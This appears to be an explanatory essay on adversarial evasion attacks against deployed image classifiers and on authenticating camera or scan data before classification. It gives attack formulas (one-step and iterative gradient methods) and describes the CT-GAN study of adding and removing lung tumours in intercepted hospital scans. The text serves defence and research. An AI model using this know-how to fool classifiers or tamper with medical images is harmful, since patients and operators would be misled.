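# Adversarial inputs to deployed classifiers, and protecting data on its way to the model

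## How adversarial inputs mislead a classifier

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories. It might sort photographs by the object they show, emails into spam and legitimate mail, or files into harmless and malicious. Most classifiers in use today learned their task from labelled examples, and nobody wrote down the rules they apply. Researchers have known for about twenty years that someone who controls only the input can often make a classifier err. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first demonstrations on spam filters to 2004.

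An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. The *perturbation* is the difference between the original input and the altered one. An *evasion attack* uses adversarial examples against a deployed model without changing the model, whereas a poisoning attack corrupts the training data.

A classifier's operator can train the model better, which may make it harder to fool, and can use cryptographic checks to show that an input reached the model unchanged from a known source. How much these checks help depends on where the attacker alters the input. They can detect a change made to a signed image file on a server, but not a change made to a road sign before a camera photographs it, though both may produce the same wrong label.

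### Scores and boundaries

An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. VGG-16, a widely used image-recognition network, takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. The network uses these to compute a score for each of 1,000 classes, and the system reports the class with the highest score. Every possible picture corresponds to a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The network divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the *decision boundary* between two regions is the set of points where the scores of their classes tie. The attacker wants to move a picture's point across a boundary, usually without changing what a person sees in the picture.

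An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack must produce a label the attacker chose in advance. For example, if the attacker wants a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign, the attack fails if the classifier labels it a yield sign. Targeted attacks are generally harder because the altered input must fall within the region the classifier assigns to one particular label.

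*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a classifier's error on an altered image as puzzling when the image looks identical to the original to the human eye and the numerical distance between the two is tiny. The error would not be surprising if the images looked different.

### The attacker's problem

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the picture that made the network output that label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The search succeeded for every sample on every network they studied. In one demonstration, they made barely visible changes to a few randomly chosen pictures of different things, and the network classified all of them as ostriches.

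Later work mostly turns the question round. It fixes how large the perturbation may be and looks for the most damaging one within that limit:

maximise loss(f(x + d), y) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier, x the original input, y its correct label and d the perturbation. The loss is the quantity that training minimizes, and it is low when the model gives the correct label a high score. The vertical bars stand for some measure of size. A common choice is the maximum norm, under which no input value may change by more than ε. Others are the Euclidean length of d and the number of input values that change.

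For a deep network nobody can solve this problem exactly, but a crude approximation goes a long way. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a single step:

d = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓ has one entry per input value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The attacker uses the same calculus as training, but adjusts the input instead of the model's weights. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every input value moves up or down by exactly ε. Any value that would leave the valid range, 0 to 255 for an 8-bit image, is then set to the nearest limit, a step that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) includes in its description of the method. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding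 it, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) writes it.

The standard illustration of this method shows a panda that the network classifies as a gibbon after the step. The ε was 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to a difference this small, because a camera discards anything finer.

A single-step attack relies on the loss rising in a roughly straight line to the edge of the allowed range. Iterative attacks avoid this by taking many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each, and pulling the result back if it exceeds the limit ε. The best known is projected gradient descent. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran it for 100 steps against an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.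 The network classified 94.1% of test images correctly without an attack, 3.7% when the attack could change each value by up to 3/255, and 0.7% when the limit was 8/255.

### Why small changes add up

A made-up linear classifier shows where the power comes from. The following numbers are an illustration and describe no real network.

Suppose the classifier multiplies each of 150,528 input values, scaled from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the products. A positive total means "stop sign". Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each value by 1/255, one brightness level. To push the total down, the attacker lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. Each change contributes 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, which is nothing. But all of the contributions have the same sign, and together they come to

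150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9

If the classifier converts its total into a probability with the usual logistic function, a drop of 5.9 in that total lowers the probability of "stop sign" from 95% to 5%.

Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change. The size per pixel is the same as before, but the contributions mostly cancel. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of terms:

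√150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 0.015

The aligned change is about 388 times as effective as random noise of the same size, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. Random noise could match it only by changing each value by 388/255, which is more than the whole range from black to white. This is why a classifier can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on a perturbation that nobody can see.

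Real models behave much like this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, a task for which the one-step method is exact. The method raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε at a quarter of the brightness range. That is a large ε, but the images have only 784 pixels, and a person can still read the digits. Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on small neural networks for handwritten digits. Perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as strong, made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

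### What the attacker has to know

The gradient formula requires the model's weights. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the weights and everything else about the system. Evaluators make this strong assumption because it gives the worst case.

A *black-box* attacker lacks this knowledge and must rely on queries or a stand-in for the model. If the system returns its scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing how the scores change. If it returns only the final label, the attacker can still trace the decision boundary one query at a time. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives little protection when anyone can use the system freely, and more when the operator limits queries or watches for unusual ones.

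In a *transfer attack*, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses full knowledge of it to compute adversarial examples, and then tries them on the real model. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a study from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, classes this as "grey-box" because the attacker needs at least a general idea of the real system's design and training data.

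Early measurements of how often adversarial examples carry over from one network to another vary widely. Szegedy and colleagues found that the smallest perturbations that fooled one digit network made a similar one err on 20.3% of images, but on only 6.6% in the opposite direction. Even the lower rate is well above chance, since somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors on either network. Goodfellow and colleagues computed much larger perturbations against one member of a group of twelve networks, and the group as a whole erred 87.9% of the time. The two results are not strictly comparable because the models differ, but the size of the perturbation clearly matters, and one that barely fools the substitute is unlikely to fool the target.

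An *adaptive* attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Many published defences worked against standard attacks but then failed against adaptive ones. Berghoff and colleagues therefore apply the rule used in cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial inputs mislead classifiers. The three main explanations involve the number of input dimensions, the near-linear behaviour of networks and the kind of pattern that networks learn.

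The argument from high dimension is that training covers very little of the input space. A VGG-16 input holds 1,204,224 bits, so there are 2 to the power of 1,204,224 possible inputs, and natural photographs are a tiny fraction of them. From any photograph, an enormous number of directions lead to inputs unlike natural photographs, where training did not determine the classifier's answer. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) makes the argument more precise. The set of inputs that a network recognizes as a given thing has far more dimensions than the set that humans recognize as that thing, and the paper treats this as the main geometric reason for adversarial examples.

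The number of input dimensions cannot fully explain vulnerability to adversarial inputs, because two networks with identical inputs can differ widely in robustness. The 2026 version of the explanation avoids this objection by counting the dimensions of the set of inputs the network accepts, rather than those of the input itself. It still needs to explain why training produces sets with so many dimensions.

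Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the near-linearity of neural networks. Designers build networks from mostly linear parts because these are easy to train, and a linear model is vulnerable to the summation worked through above. The score shifts by ε · m · n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n only as long as the weights do not shrink in proportion. This explanation led to a fast attack that works. It also predicts that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than rare pockets, which helps explain transfer.

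*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption and found it false for the networks it examined. A network's output changes slope more often along the path from an image to its adversarial counterpart than along a random direction. This weakens the linearity explanation more than the attack method, since an attacker needs only a rough idea of which direction increases the classifier's error. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not explain all the mistakes that different models share.

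*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) explains adversarial inputs in terms of the features a classifier learns, and supports the explanation with an experiment. In a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is any numerical measurement g(x) of the input. A feature is *useful* if y · g(x) is positive on average, so that it tends to point to the right class. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each input. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robustly useful. Because training rewards only accuracy, a network will learn non-robust features wherever the data contain them, whether or not a human can see them.

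Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed every training image in CIFAR-10 so that an ordinary network took it for a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set is full of mistakes, with dogs labelled as cats and so on. They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images. When the wrong labels had been drawn at random, the network got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. When every class had one fixed wrong label, so that the visible content was consistently associated with the wrong label, accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have carried real information about the classes. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones.

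This accounts for transfer, since two networks trained on similar data will find the same hidden patterns. It does not cover every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues conceded in a footnote. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many it leaves out by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If a perturbation also affects the copies, it presumably exploits something in the data. If it hardly affects them, it exploits a quirk of one set of weights, which they call an *adversarial bug*. When perturbations were limited to 3/255, 39.6% of the successful examples barely affected the copies, compared with only 0.2% at a limit of 8/255. That would also help explain why the smallest perturbations transfer poorly.

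Some researchers have also objected to the word "feature." *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of ordinary ones, such as a dog's nose, rather than alien patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks why a network should not be able to learn good general representations from non-robust features alone if they are as useful as natural ones.

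A newer candidate explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that features share directions and changing one disturbs others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that changing the degree of superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and vice versa. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that superposition is enough to produce the vulnerability, but that nobody has shown it is necessary.

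Several of these explanations may hold at once, although the papers' titles make them sound more exclusive. In all of them, the weakness comes from what ordinary training produces, so an operator cannot fix it by patching a single faulty line of code and has no reason to expect the next model to be free of it.

### When nobody is looking

Most of this research considers only perturbations too small to see. This restriction simplifies the mathematics, and it matters when a person checks the input, but often no one does. Berghoff and colleagues give network traffic analysis as a case where even an obvious change might go unnoticed.

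Many deployed systems rely on the classifier alone to inspect inputs, so an attack only has to get past the classifier. Attackers in the field seem to have realized this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, websites that imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring parts of the image, without computing gradients.

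### The data path

The formulas above add d to the numbers just as they enter the model. Few real attackers can reach that point, so most alter the input earlier, and the change has to survive everything that happens to the input afterwards. For a physical object, that includes variations in viewing angle, lighting and dirt on the lens. Physical attacks therefore take much more work than digital ones, but they are still possible.

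The *data path* is the full sequence of steps from the origin of an input to the model:

1. The scene or the author. A camera records something in the world, or a person writes a file. Someone who puts stickers on a traffic sign acts here. So does the author of a malicious program, who writes the very file that the malware scanner will judge.
2. The sensor, which is the *capture point*: the place where a physical scene becomes data. An attacker who controls the inside of a camera can falsify a picture before the camera signs it.
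3. The link, meaning the cable, network or software interface that carries the data onwards. A virtual camera, a program that poses as a real one, feeds false video into an identity check at this step.
4. Storage. An intruder on a hospital network can alter medical scans in the archive or on their way into it.
5. Preprocessing, where software crops, rescales or converts the data to fit the model. Some images show one thing at full size and another once the software has shrunk them. The attacker prepares the file earlier, but the false content appears only here.
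6. The model, which receives the finished numbers and computes its scores. In an evasion attack it works exactly as its developers left it.

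## Why and how to authenticate an input before classification

Authenticating an input means checking, before the classifier receives it, that it came from the expected source and that nobody changed it on the way. The check doesn't change the classifier, which would misread an altered image just as badly as before if one got through.

The check concerns three properties. *Integrity* means that data have not changed since a stated point, *authenticity* means that they come from their stated source, and *freshness* means that they are current and not a replayed recording. Berghoff and colleagues define integrity more broadly, as a guarantee that data are complete, correct and free of tampering. Cryptography can show that data are complete and free of tampering, but not that they are correct, so it cannot detect that a road sign was altered before the camera photographed it.

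### The argument and its weak points

Authenticating an input before classification helps because an attacker can exploit the classifier's weakness only where they can write a perturbation into the input. A cryptographic check works equally well against every perturbation, however cleverly the attacker computed it.

An evasion attack leaves the model alone, so almost by definition the attacker must write to its input. Writing here includes more than adding a perturbation to someone else's picture. Someone who creates a malicious program writes the whole file, and an attacker may also just select which inputs the classifier receives. Every classifier gets some ordinary inputs wrong, so an attacker who can choose which genuine pictures reach it, or hold back the ones it would get right, can cause errors without changing any pixels. A useful check therefore has to cover the order and completeness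 of a sequence of images as well as the content of each one.

An attacker who cannot alter data at one step of its path to the classifier cannot exploit the weakness there, but may still do so at another step. For example, securing a cable does not protect the archive. Berghoff and colleagues expect a reasonable attacker to take the easiest route available, and to try routes previously ignored once defenders have closed the easy ones. The effort depends partly, in their view, on how far the attack can be automated and whether someone has to be physically present. An intruder on a server can run a program that alters every image passing through it, while someone with stickers has to go to the road sign and affects only the cars that drive past. Closing the remote route is therefore very useful even if the roadside one stays open.

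An attacker who can overwrite images in transit often does not need adversarial examples, since any false picture would do. Authentication blocks this cruder substitution too. An adversarial perturbation is useful to the attacker when a doctor or a guard looks at the same picture as the classifier, because they may notice a swapped image but will not notice a faint perturbation.

The strongest argument for authenticating an input is that the check does not depend on how the attacker optimised the perturbation, because the gradient of the classifier's loss contains no information about a secret key stored in a camera. Defences that rely on the model lack this independence, and their record is poor. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented 13 defences. They also cite a result that detecting adversarial examples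 is as hard as building a classifier that resists them. An attacker can still get around a cryptographic check by stealing the key, finding a bug in the checking software, or moving to a part of the data path that the check does not cover, but better optimisation does not help with any of these.

Authentication also makes it harder to experiment on the real model. If the model accepts only authenticated images from one camera, a remote attacker cannot send it thousands of trial pictures. *Input threats*, part of a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), estimates that evasion without knowledge of the model takes thousands of queries, but that a transfer attack takes none. Blocking queries therefore makes the first kind of black-box attack harder but does little to prevent the second.

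### The source has to be honest

The argument assumes that the source produced correct data before the check began. Berghoff and colleagues point out that a developer can use cryptography to protect a training data set in transmission, but cannot be sure, even with a trusted supplier, that the data were correct to begin with. The same limit applies to a single photograph sent for classification.

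Two examples show how the premise fails. Both come from a guide by AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency for the supervision of artificial intelligence, to the cybersecurity duties in the European Union's AI Act. One is a system that records attendance at work by recognising employees on camera. An attacker could wear a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern, so that the system mistakes the wearer for someone else or fails to find them in its database. Every frame would be authentic, since the camera did record that T-shirt. The other is a system that decides on applications for public aid, using data that the applicants type in themselves. A login can establish who the applicant is, but the applicant is the person with a reason to submit a misleading input.

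A login authenticates the sender of an image but doesn't establish where the sender got it. OWASP recommends restricting the use of a model to approved and identifiable users, which reduces the number of possible attackers and makes it easier to trace an attack to an account. It also notes that insiders can misuse their access and that outsiders can take over a legitimate account.

Designers try to start protecting data as close as possible to where the data are created. If a computer in the boot of a car authenticates the video, an attacker can still tamper with the cable from the camera. If the camera's main processor does it, the attacker has to get inside the camera. If the image sensor chip does it, the attacker can target little except the chip, the optics and the scene.

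### Hashes, MACs and signatures

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. Changing one bit of a picture gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pictures with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who alters a picture can send the new fingerprint with it, and the receiver will find that the two match. A hash protects data only if the fingerprint arrives by a route that the attacker cannot tamper with.

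A *message authentication code*, or MAC, solves this with a secret key shared by sender and receiver. The sender uses the key and the data to compute a short tag, and the receiver recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. An attacker without the key can do little better than guess the tag. A single guess at a 128-bit tag has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right, or about 1 in 3.4 × 10^38.

The drawback of a MAC is that the receiver holds the same key as the sender and could also have made the tag. This is harmless when a car's computer only needs to check whether a frame came from the car's own camera, but it is a problem if the recording later becomes evidence in a dispute, because whoever controlled the computer could have forged it.

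A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The camera signs its data with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to make new signatures. The receiver must know that the public key really belongs to the camera. Usually a trusted organisation vouches for this in a signed certificate, an arrangement called *public key infrastructure*. Berghoff and colleagues add that somebody must properly check the identity of the key holders. If an attacker can obtain a certificate in the camera's name, the attacker's signatures will pass the receiver's check even though the data didn't come from the camera.

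### One frame, step by step

Suppose a camera and a car's computer share a secret key K. The camera has an identity number, and it keeps a counter that goes up by one with every frame. For each frame the following happens:

1. The sensor records the frame and increases the counter.
2. It computes tag = MAC(K, identity, counter, format, frame). The format gives the width, height and number of bits per pixel, since the same bytes read with a different width make a different picture. Each field has a fixed length, so that nobody can shift bytes from one field into the next.
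3. It sends the identity, counter, format, frame and tag.
4. The receiver looks up the key of the camera it expects on this connection, recomputes the tag from what has arrived, and compares.
5. If the tags match, the receiver checks that the identity is the right one and that the counter is higher than the last one it accepted.
6. Only then does the frame go on to preprocessing, and from there to the classifier.

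The receiver has to check the tag before preprocessing, because resizing or converting a frame changes nearly every value in it and the original tag would no longer match. The receiver must also pass on the same copy of the frame that it checked. If it checks one copy in memory and then reads the frame again from a place where other programs can write, an attacker can alter the frame between the check and the second read.

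The table shows how the scheme responds to different attempts.

| What arrives at the receiver | Tag | Identity and counter |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine frame with one pixel changed | Fails | Not reached |
| A false frame made without the key | Fails | Not reached |
| An old frame, sent again unchanged | Passes | Fails, counter already used |
| An old frame with a new counter value | Fails | Not reached |
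| A frame from another camera with its own key | Fails | Not reached |
| A frame from another camera with the same key | Passes | Fails, wrong identity |
| Genuine frames, held back and delivered late in the right order | Passes | Passes |
| A genuine frame of an altered traffic sign | Passes | Passes |
| A frame falsified inside the camera before step 2 | Passes | Passes |

The counter lets the receiver reject replayed frames. A replayed frame has a valid tag because the camera made it, perhaps yesterday on an empty road. If the attacker edits the counter, the tag no longer matches. The counter must not return to zero with the same key when the camera restarts, or the receiver could accept yesterday's recording. To prevent this, the camera can keep the counter in permanent memory or agree on a new key each time it starts.

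A counter shows the order of frames, and a gap in the count reveals dropped ones, but it does not show how old a frame is. An attacker who delays the whole stream by two seconds without dropping any frames passes every check in the list. To catch this, the camera can include the time in the tagged data, which requires the camera and receiver to synchronise their clocks. Alternatively, the receiver can occasionally send the camera a random number and require it in the next tag, which then cannot be older than that number.

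In the last two rows of the table, the alteration happens before the tag is created, so the classifier receives a misleading picture even though the authentication works as intended. Changing the counter or the key length would not prevent this.

### Why encryption alone is not enough

Encryption hides data from anyone without the key, but some widely used kinds still allow attackers who cannot read a picture to change it to their advantage.

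A *stream cipher* encrypts a picture with a secret, random-looking sequence of bits. The sender flips each picture bit whose matching secret bit is 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The receiver repeats the process to recover the original. Suppose a pixel has brightness 200, or 11001000 in binary. If an attacker who doesn't know the key flips the last bit of the encrypted value, the receiver will decrypt it to 11001001, or 201, without any error.

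The damage this does depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who already has a copy of the picture, for example because it is a stored image from a public source, can work out exactly which bits to flip for any perturbation, including one computed with the gradient method. The altered ciphertext then decrypts to the adversarial example. An attacker who does not know the picture can still flip the last bits of pixels, but this randomly makes some pixels one brightness level brighter and others one level darker, and classifiers tolerate such noise well.

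Other kinds of encryption garble part of the picture when someone tampers with it, but the receiver can't rely on that to detect tampering either. *Authenticated encryption* solves this by hiding the data and also producing a tag over them. AESIA's table of controls for training data recommends encryption in transit "with a guarantee of authenticity". For camera frames, the tag is what protects the classifier, though hiding the content may also be necessary for the privacy of the people in the picture.

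### Keys and attestation

The scheme's security depends on keeping the key secret. If the key is stored in the camera's ordinary memory, anyone who extracts the software can read it and tag whatever they like. Manufacturers can instead put it in a protected chip that computes tags on request and never releases the key. Each camera should have its own key, because if a whole product line shared one, an attacker could take apart a single second-hand camera and forge video from all of them.

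Even if a protected chip holds the key, an attacker who takes over the camera's software can send the chip false frames to tag, because the chip cannot distinguish them from real ones. It therefore helps the receiver to know which software the camera is running, and *attestation* provides signed evidence of this.

The usual procedure begins when the device starts. Each piece of software computes the hash of the next piece before running it, and the protected chip records these hashes. The receiver then sends a random number. The chip signs the recorded hashes together with that number, so an attacker cannot replay an attestation made before the break-in. The receiver compares the hashes with a list of approved versions and accepts frames from the camera only if they match.

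Attestation shows which software the device loaded, but not whether that software has faults, and an attacker who exploits a fault after start-up may leave the recorded hashes unchanged. When someone discovers a serious flaw in a version, that version has to come off the approved list. Any camera still running it will then fail attestation, so the operator needs to update the cameras first.

### What to do when a check fails

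A mismatched tag shows that something is wrong with the frame but does not identify the cause, which may be an attack or a loose connector. In either case, the system should not pass the frame to the classifier and needs a fallback.

When an image fails authentication in a hospital archive or an identity check, the software can refuse it, raise an alarm and ask for a new one, but a moving car cannot wait for a new image. At 30 frames a second and 100 km/h, the car travels about 0.9 metres between frames, so skipping one rejected frame does little harm. If rejections continue for a second, the car travels 28 metres without that camera.

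Berghoff and colleagues write that a system that detects an attack on its input can raise an alarm, or pass the suspicious input to another system or to a person. They point out that asking a person is by definition incompatible with fully autonomous driving. For safety-critical systems running several models at once, they suggest moving to a safe fall-back state if the models disagree. A car could respond to a failed camera in the same way. OWASP's list of responses includes stopping the current process, preserving logs for investigation and switching to a more cautious mode with reduced functions. OWASP warns that overly aggressive responses can disrupt legitimate use through false alarms.

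False alarms are a smaller problem for a MAC than for software that looks for unusual inputs, because a genuine frame that arrives unchanged always passes, however unusual the picture. But a single bit flipped in transmission invalidates the whole frame, even though no viewer would notice it and it probably wouldn't affect a classifier. The link therefore needs good error correction.

The attacker may also want the check to fail. Someone who can interfere with the cable can corrupt every frame, leaving the system without usable camera input. This detectable failure is usually much better than a hidden manipulation, because the system can slow down, rely on other sensors or call for help. But if the software stays available by ignoring authentication tags after repeated failures, the attacker can cause enough failures to bypass the check and then send manipulated frames.

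### The load on a camera

A 4K camera frame has 3840 by 2160 pixels. At 12 bits per pixel, the raw data come to

3840 × 2160 × 12 / 8 = 12,441,600 bytes, or about 12.4 MB a frame

and at 30 frames a second to about 373 MB a second. The MAC has to process every one of these bytes, once in the camera and once more at the receiver.

A signature takes more computation than a hash-based MAC, but the relative difference shrinks as frames get larger. Both methods have to hash the full frame. Signature methods generally then perform one slow calculation on the short hash, which takes the same time for a 12 MB frame as for a one-line text message.

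The speeds in this example are made up. Suppose a processor hashes 1 GB a second and needs 1 millisecond for the public-key calculation. A MAC then takes about 12.4 milliseconds a frame and a signature about 13.4. The next frame arrives after 33.3 milliseconds, so both fit, and the signature takes only 8% longer. Now suppose a simple processor hashes at the same speed using a dedicated circuit, but needs 50 milliseconds for the public-key calculation. The MAC still takes 12.4 milliseconds, but the signature takes 62.4, so the camera immediately falls behind.

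Dividing the frame into smaller pieces changes the comparison between MACs and signatures more. To let a receiver start work before the whole frame arrives, the sender could tag every line of pixels. Each frame has 2,160 lines of 5,760 bytes, so video at 30 frames per second would need 64,800 tags per second. MACs are still reasonably practical at this rate because each tag adds little computation. Signatures that take 1 millisecond each would take almost 65 seconds to compute for every second of video.

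There are two common ways to avoid signing every frame. The first is for the camera to collect the hashes of 30 frames and sign them together once a second. This suits a recording kept as evidence, but a car that waited for the signature would be acting on pictures up to a second old. The second is for the camera and the receiving device to use public-key cryptography once, when they start, to identify each other and agree on a shared key, and then use a MAC for every frame. Secure web connections work in much the same way. The second method is normally the sensible choice for live video into a classifier.

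The tags take up almost no room. At thirty a second, 16-byte tags add 480 bytes per second to a stream of 373 million, and 64-byte signatures add 1,920. The main expenses are hardware that can keep up with the stream and key management for many thousands of devices over their working lives.

### What official bodies recommend

Berghoff and colleagues at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security call defences inside the AI system "a last line of defense" that other mechanisms should reinforce. They complain that almost all the research up to 2020 had concentrated on these defences and neglected everything around the model.

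For the development stage, they propose applying cryptographic hashes and signatures to the training data, the models and a detailed log of the training process. An inspector could then establish with high probability that nobody had poisoned the data, provided the source was trustworthy. They leave attacks that reach a working model's input through the hardware or operating system to ordinary IT security, but warn that such attacks can be harder to notice when the software is a black box. The same tools could naturally be extended to live camera frames, but the practical demands differ because a developer signs a data set only once and can take hours to do it.

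The assessment by Vassilev and colleagues for the US standards institute NIST supports the German view that the model alone is not enough. They find that three kinds of mitigation have held up against strong attacks: training on adversarial examples, classifying under added random noise, and formal proof. All three act on the model and either reduce accuracy or add computing time. Designing models that resist evasion and stay accurate "remains an open problem". These limits are a good reason to look for protection outside the model, but they don't show that authentication will work in a particular system.

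Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which the Act defines by the harm they could do to health, safety or fundamental rights, to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Providers must also take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. The Article does not name a technique and requires only that the solutions suit the circumstances and the risks. An authentication tag on every frame could reasonably count as a measure to detect false input, but a provider could hardly rely on it alone where the obvious attack is a sticker or a T-shirt in the camera's view.

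These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the obligations until 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). AESIA's guide, last revised in December 2025, predates the change. The guide is not legally binding, and the agency announced that it would update the text once the Omnibus had passed.

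AESIA describes control over access to all of a system's assets as "the first and real line of defence" for many AI-specific measures. These assets include the training data, the model and the development tools, and the control consists of roles, passwords and logs. Input authentication is a related but separate measure. A well-run access policy stops a stranger from opening the image archive, and if the stranger gets in anyway and changes an image, an authentication tag exposes the change.

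For inputs that an attacker wholly or partly controls, AESIA recommends removing noise and out-of-range values, keeping a history of inputs so that a series of nearly identical ones raises an alarm, and closing direct data entry to the public unless it is strictly necessary. These are reasonable precautions, and the alarm could expose someone probing the model with small variations. Some of the agency's advice on the model itself is weaker. To resist evasion, it suggests *defensive distillation*, which trains a second network on the output scores of a first one, but Vassilev and colleagues list an attack that has been effective against this defence. AESIA also suggests using separate networks to spot adversarial inputs, and the NIST report describes the difficulties of this approach at length. A provider could meet every item in the guide's table and still have a classifier that a determined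 attacker can fool.

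## Medical scans altered on a hospital network

Authenticating the input should work better for hospital scans than for most other data. A technician takes the scan in a closed room after confirming the patient's identity, so an attacker has little chance to put something misleading in front of the machine. The scan then crosses a network, sits in an archive and may pass through several more computers before a radiologist or a classifier reads it. An attacker can usually alter the scan most easily on this route, after the scanner could have signed it.

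### From the scanner to the reader

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual layout of a hospital's imaging network, based on technical literature and the researchers' surveys of hospitals. An ordinary PC, typically running Windows, controls the scanner and sends each scan to the *picture archiving and communication system* (PACS), which stores the hospital's images. Radiologists fetch scans from the PACS server, mostly on workstations in their department but sometimes on a personal computer or a phone. Other departments can also open the scans, and some hospitals run a web server for viewing them in a browser. Software that looks for signs of disease uses the same files.

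Many archives are connected to the internet only indirectly. For example, the assistant who schedules patients needs both email and access to the archive's network.

Nearly all of this equipment uses *DICOM* (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), a 1993 standard that defines both a file format and a way of sending the files. A DICOM file contains the pixels and a header with details such as the patient's name and date of birth, the time of the scan and the scanner's settings. Unique identifiers link each image to a series, each series to an examination and each examination to a patient. A CT scan, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the body from X-ray slices, often consists of several hundred files, one for each slice.

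### How the researchers changed lung scans

Mirsky and colleagues wanted to know whether someone on this network could change a patient's diagnosis. With a hospital's permission, they connected a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the archive's network, so that everything the scanner sent passed through it. They scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the result. One copy of the scan went unprotected to an internal web viewer. The other went to the archive over TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, but its content was readable too.

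Mirsky and colleagues used public scans to develop the alteration method, which relies on *generative adversarial networks*. One neural network produces false images while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The researchers trained one pair of networks to add lung tumours and another to remove them. Both pairs work on a small cube of lung, 32 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) on each side. The software blanks out the middle of the cube, the network fills the hole to match the surrounding tissue, and the software pastes the result back into the scan, which can have more than 157 million voxels.

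The two networks fill the hole differently because they were trained on different examples. The first was trained only on cubes containing a large nodule, a round lump that may be cancer. The researchers turned 169 of these cubes into 11,323 training examples by flipping, shifting and rotating them. The second network was trained only on tiny, benign nodules, so it replaces a tumour with tissue that looks healthy.

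In a cruder method, the researchers' software pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans. A radiologist recognised all ten as fakes but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

### What the radiologists and the screening model saw

Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience read the scans, as did a deep-learning model that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017 for diagnosing lung cancer. The first trial used 80 scans: 30 with added tumours, 30 with tumours removed and 20 unaltered. The radiologists did not know that any had been altered. On the unaltered scans, the four readers raised no false alarms and between them missed one patient with cancer.

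The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of cases with an added tumour and declared the patient healthy in 94% of cases with tumours removed. They thought a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Mirsky and colleagues report that the model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was altered. Their detailed counts for removals are slightly lower, with each radiologist misdiagnosing 26 to 28 of 30 patients and the model misdiagnosing 26.

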